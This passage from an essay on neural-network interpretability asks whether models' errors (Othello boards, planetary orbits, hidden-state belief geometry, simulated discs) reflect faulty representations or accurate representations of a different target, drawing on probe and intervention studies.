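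Some ordinary mistakes are therefore unlike the false memories, because the model had the correct answer available and gave another. The remaining mistakes are harder to classify because Ravulapalli and colleagues read the activations at the end of the question, where the model is already retrieving its answer. If the probe finds the wrong word there, the model may have stored the wrong pair, or stored the right pair and retrieved a different one.

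Models that process images provide better evidence of a faulty structure. These models often attach a feature to the wrong object when several objects share features. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) found that the internal markers for the objects' positions are degraded in such images, and a successful intervention supports the view that this degradation is a key cause of the mistakes. But a degraded marker, like the most corrupted signals in the taxi network, may indicate no position rather than a false one.

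When a prompt describes a family and then asks about it, the model processes the description first, so its stored record of the family is the same whatever the question. Researchers could collect longer descriptions that lead to ordinary mistakes and ask every possible question about each one. A wrong link should affect all the answers that depend on it, as in the family of five generations, while a retrieval failure might affect only one. Researchers could also replace the vectors for one person at a time with vectors from a description that the model handled correctly. If a single replacement corrected the whole group of answers, the model had misrepresented that person's place in the family.

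If a model's ordinary line-breaking errors come from miscounting characters, they should be most common when the next word only just fits or only just fails to fit. Gurnee and colleagues' probes decoded the count in an early layer with a typical error of five characters. Some of that error may come from the probes, and later layers may correct some of the rest. But if the model's final count were typically off by that much, the model would wrongly fit "aluminum", which is only two characters too long, onto the line about a third of the time. It would make this mistake about 2% of the time with a word ten characters too long. The decoded count should also be too low when the model runs past the edge and too high when it breaks the line early.

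Gurnee and colleagues mention that the model can also err by predicting the wrong word. If it predicts "aluminum" and the next word is "tin", it will break the line too early even if its count is exact.

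## Networks that accurately represent something other than the expected target

Researchers can also attribute an error to an internal structure that accurately represents its target, because they compare the structure with something it never had the function of representing.

### Which inputs does a network treat as alike?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, introduced a test for this problem, the inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others when it has only a few examples. For Othello, the test works like this:

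1. The researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They take 100 sequences of moves, each with the label of the board it leads to, and fine-tune a copy of the network on them, which means training it a little further on this new task.
3. They record the copy's answers for other sequences.
4. They repeat this 100 times with new labels, always starting from the original network.

If the network generalises by board, sequences that lead to the same board should get the same answer from every copy. Sequences that lead to different boards should get the same answer only about half the time. Let m(x) be a copy's answer for sequence x and φ(x) the board that x leads to. The two scores are

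R-IB = P[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)],

rescaled so that 1 is perfect. R-IB measures whether the network respects the board and D-IB whether it distinguishes between boards. Despite its name, the test is not a probe in the sense used so far, because it reads answers and not activations.

### Planets and the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits with a force that depends on two masses and the distance between them, F = Gm₁m₂/r². Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, with the planets' coordinates as tokens. Its squared error in predicting the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

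The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the network to output simple functions of a planet's position, its velocity and the masses. They compared these copies with an "oracle", a small model that received the position, velocity and masses directly. Unlike the oracle, the copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the network to output the force. Given the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, it predicted the force at the other points badly. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems, then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions.

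| Sample | Formula that best fits the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas don't even contain the distance. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But according to their appendix, the samples were random draws from a single test set. A network that applied one consistent law, even a wrong one, should have produced roughly the same formula each time. The network's predictions more likely follow no simple formula.

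The test was also hard for a reason unrelated to understanding gravity. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does, so the path doesn't reveal the force. The researchers partly made up for this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with masses from the same range, whose two paths reveal the masses. The force law obtained from that network was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong.

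A model can also fail this kind of test even if it has learned the law. Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 chatbots (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in an orbit and 10 of its 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. The chatbots' guesses for the other 440 were mostly poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training data.

### Different boards, same legal moves

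Vafa and colleagues suggested that the Othello network might group boards by their legal moves instead of representing the board itself, because it learned only to predict the next move.

Black's first move can illustrate this. Whether black plays F5 or E6, black then has discs on D5, E4, E5 and the square just played, and white has only D4.

| | Black opened with F5 | Black opened with E6 |
|---|---|---|
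| White's legal moves | D6, F4, F6 | D6, F4, F6 |
| Black's legal moves if white plays D6 | C3, C4, C5, C6, C7 | C3, C4, C5, C6, C7 |
| Black's legal moves if white plays F4 | C3, D3, E3, F3, G3 | C3, D3, E3, F3, G3 |
| Black's legal moves if white plays F6 | C4, D3, E6, F7 | C4, D3, F5, G6 |

A network that treated the two boards as one would predict white's move perfectly. The difference affects black's reply only if white plays F6, but it can matter later in the game. For example, if white plays D6 and black plays C4, white can play B3 or G5 only if black opened with F5.

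The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. The four other types of network tested showed a gap in the same direction. On the most natural reading of the rescaling, the fine-tuned copies gave both boards the same answer in about 77% of pairs with the same legal moves and 69% of pairs with different ones. These figures would have been 100% and 50% if the network had grouped boards purely by legal moves, so legal moves explain only part of its failure to tell boards apart.

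Even that part could have another explanation, because boards with the same legal moves probably also tend to have more discs in common. The two boards in the example differ in only two squares, so an accurate internal map of boards would put them close together. A network trained on only 100 random labels will tend to give neighbouring boards the same label. Researchers could check this by comparing only pairs of boards that differ in the same number of squares.

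The random labels may also explain why Othello training seemed not to help. A transformer without this training had almost the same R-IB as the trained one (0.708 against 0.703) and a higher D-IB (0.843 against 0.624). But the training helped a great deal when the new task depended systematically on the board. It raised accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% in predicting whether black or white has more discs.

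More direct evidence comes from networks that Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned to output the whole board. Mamba networks, an alternative to transformers, often got some squares wrong, but the boards they produced frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true ones. The wrong squares are errors if the target was the board, but not if it was the set of legal moves.

### A wrong guess from accurate probabilities

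Networks can also make wrong guesses because the evidence is misleading. Suppose a machine has two hidden states. In state 1 it prints A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and in state 2 the probabilities are reversed. After each letter it switches state with probability 0.1. An ideal observer knows these rules but sees only the letters. If the observer gives state 1 a probability of p and the machine prints A, the new probability is

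p′ = (0.72p + 0.02(1 − p)) / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)).

The 0.72 is the chance that a machine in state 1 prints A and stays there (0.8 × 0.9), and the 0.02 is the chance that a machine in state 2 prints A and switches to state 1 (0.2 × 0.1). Starting from 0.5, the probability of state 1 rises to 0.74 after one A and 0.84 after two. The observer then assigns a probability of 0.70 to a third A.

In the other 16% of cases, the machine is in state 2 and will print B four times out of five, so a network that guesses A will usually be wrong. But if the network internally gives state 1 a probability of 0.84, it has represented the uncertainty accurately and made the best possible guess. A network that didn't account for switching would give state 1 a probability of 0.94. It would also guess A and be right just as often here, but it would misrepresent the probability.

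Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such probabilities, which they call belief states, in small transformers trained on the output of processes with hidden states. One process had three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the possible belief states form a fractal. A linear probe found the same fractal in the network's activations, including on inputs not used to fit the probe. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fractal disappeared.

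This result doesn't separate belief states from a simpler target, the probabilities of the next token. In the two-state machine, the probability of A is 0.2 + 0.6p, so a map of belief states is also a map of next-token probabilities. The three-state process has the same limitation. Shai and colleagues therefore used another process, which outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. For an observer who knows where each group of three begins, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but predicting the third requires remembering the first. Distances in the network's map matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. The map appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all layers, and they did not test whether the network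 uses it.

Later work extended the finding. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains how attention could build such a map. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) found that one transformer contained separate maps for two interacting agents.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models on 40 hidden processes that the models had not been trained on. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters from one process. Linear probes decoded the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted belief states better than the true next-letter probabilities could.

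Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations to match a different belief state, and the models' predictions changed to match that state. Inserting a random belief state didn't have this effect. Since a change in belief usually changes the next-letter probabilities, the researchers also tried changes that left those probabilities alone. These affected what probes read in later layers, but it is unclear whether they affect the model's predictions of later letters.

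### Explaining away any error

The network that gives state 1 a probability of 0.94 has made an error, but someone could defend it as an ideal observer of a machine that never switches. They could also say that the orbit network accurately represents gravity in a universe where the force is proportional to cos(sin(0.48/m₁)). Five Othello boards can be sorted into groups in 52 ways. Whichever way a network sorts them, someone can think of a property that fits the grouping and claim that the network represents it accurately.

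Cummins's program that plays perfect "schess" is an earlier example of choosing the target after seeing the errors. If researchers may do this, no network ever misrepresents anything, and saying that a network "has a different target" no longer explains its errors.

An obvious safeguard is to determine the target from the training or the task before looking at the errors. This works well for the two-state machine, because the training data come from a machine that switches, so 0.94 is wrong. Shai and colleagues likewise derived the fractal pattern from the process that generated the data.

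It works less well for Othello, because the training suggests two targets. Legal moves are enough to predict the next move, but the network also has to predict every later one. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, use a definition that takes the whole future into account. Two histories h₁ and h₂ belong to the same "causal state" only if

P(future | h₁) = P(future | h₂).

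The openings F5 and E6 have different causal states, because the legal replies to F6 differ. On this definition, a perfect predictor has to distinguish them, which favours the board as the target. But a transformer has access to the whole list of moves at every turn, so it could represent the two boards the same way when predicting white's move and still distinguish them later.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, measured what training rewarded, separating squares that affect the legal next moves from squares that don't. Probes decoded the relevant squares more accurately, and the gap grew in deeper layers. But the network also learned the other squares, which the researchers traced to two sources. Later predictions can use what the network computed at earlier moves, so tracking a square now can improve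 a later prediction. The network also uses the same weights at every move, so what it learns about a square when the square is relevant still applies when it isn't.

On an account like Shea's, which derives function from learning, the first source is good evidence that the board is the target, because tracking these squares improved later predictions. The second is weaker evidence, because it could make the squares readable merely as a side effect. The network's errors are still about the board, even though the legal-moves idea correctly predicts where the network's representation of the board will be least accurate. That pattern reflects which errors training corrects most strongly.

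### Predicting new errors

A proposed target should also predict errors that nobody has looked at yet. The defender's claim about the 0.94 network can be tested with five As followed by five Bs. For an observer of a machine that never switches, the letters would cancel out and the probability of state 1 would return to 0.5. For the real machine, the ideal probability is 0.13. If the network gives 0.5, it does behave as if the machine never switched. This would help explain its errors but not make them accurate, because the data still come from a machine that switches.

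If the Othello network had permanently lost the difference between F5 and E6, then after white plays F6 it should confuse the two lists of replies and often predict E6 when that square is already occupied. Such mistakes must be rare, since 99.9% of the top predictions by Vafa and colleagues' transformer were legal. So the original network either keeps such boards apart or recovers the difference when the legal moves depend on it. Grouping by legal moves is a better description of how the fine-tuned copies generalise than of what the original network represents.

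### Comparing targets by intervention

Brodjian and colleagues compared two possible targets. They trained transformers on a simple world in which two discs move at constant speed. The network receives only a row of pixels, each showing which disc, if any, one ray in a fan hits, and predicts the next row. The network might represent the discs' positions, or only their appearance, meaning where each disc falls in the row and how many rays it covers.

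Probes decoded the positions well, with an R² of about 0.9. The researchers then moved a disc by changing the activations along the directions the probes used, either in one step with a linear probe or in many small steps with a nonlinear one. In the table, a score of −1 means the prediction still matched the old scene, and +1 means it matched the new one. The researchers counted an edit as successful only if it scored at least 0.4 and clearly improved the whole predicted row.

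| Rays | Position, single step | Position, small steps | Appearance, single step | Appearance, small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.31 | +0.31 |
| 16 | +0.16 | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.28 |
| 8 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.38 | +0.46 |
| 5 | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.51 | +0.60 |

Editing positions never worked, while editing appearance worked with few rays. This suggests that the network accurately represents how the discs look, and that a researcher who expected a map of positions would be wrong to fault it for misrepresenting them. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because appearance came in a few categories and position was continuous. With 8 rays, dividing the positions into evenly spaced categories also improved the edits, but less than the appearance categories did.

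Brodjian and colleagues also trained a small model to turn the discs' true positions directly into activations, and with these activations the network did predict the new scene. But the method worked only from the layers where the network had already partly drawn the next row, so they think it was inserting a rough picture of that row. This kind of intervention could therefore succeed even if the network does not represent positions.

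The researchers also tested a prediction of this idea. If the network tracks only appearance because the viewpoint never changes, then changing the viewpoint for every row should force it to track positions. With 8 rays, this change raised the scores for editing positions from +0.21 and −0.07 to +0.55 and +0.42. The improvement disappeared when the last stage of the network could reread the whole history, also as predicted. Confirming these predictions supports the claim of a different target much more strongly than finding a good fit afterwards would.

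### Does the orbit network represent ellipses?

The orbit network might similarly represent Kepler's ellipses accurately without representing Newton's forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found this in some new networks. They gave these networks coordinates as continuous numbers, added noise to the earlier positions during training, and varied how many past positions each network received.

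| Positions visible | R² for the ellipse's size and shape | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | About 0.999 |

A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. One that sees only two needs something like the force, because over a short time step Δt the next position is approximately

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aΔt²,

where a is the acceleration that the force produces. If researchers had looked only for forces in the first kind of network, they would have found a blurred version of Newton and missed an almost perfect Kepler.

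Fixing the target in advance can't decide whether a network represents a planet's position and velocity or its ellipse and place on it, because each pair determines the other once the strength of the sun's pull is known. A perfect predictor could therefore represent either. An intervention could decide, for example by enlarging the represented ellipse and checking whether the predicted path becomes larger, but Liu and colleagues relied on probes.

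Their result also doesn't show that the network Vafa and colleagues trained represents an ellipse. That network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn which tokens stood for nearby coordinates. Liu and colleagues examined the learned token vectors and could recover the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. Points on a circle came out as four blurred clouds. Later layers may hold a better map, since the network predicts orbits so accurately, but there is no evidence yet that they contain an ellipse.

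The best diagnosis is therefore that the original network has no representation of forces, rather than a faulty law of gravity that could be corrected. Training never required it to output a force, its answers after fine-tuning fit no consistent law, and researchers have not found a structure in it that accurately represents something else and explains its predictions. It may predict orbits with many local rules, as Othello-GPT seems to do for much of the board.

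The diagnosis could still change. Researchers could fine-tune the original network to output the size and shape of each ellipse, using as few examples as they used for forces. If it quickly learned to do this for new solar systems, ellipses would become a serious candidate for its target, and researchers would next try editing them.
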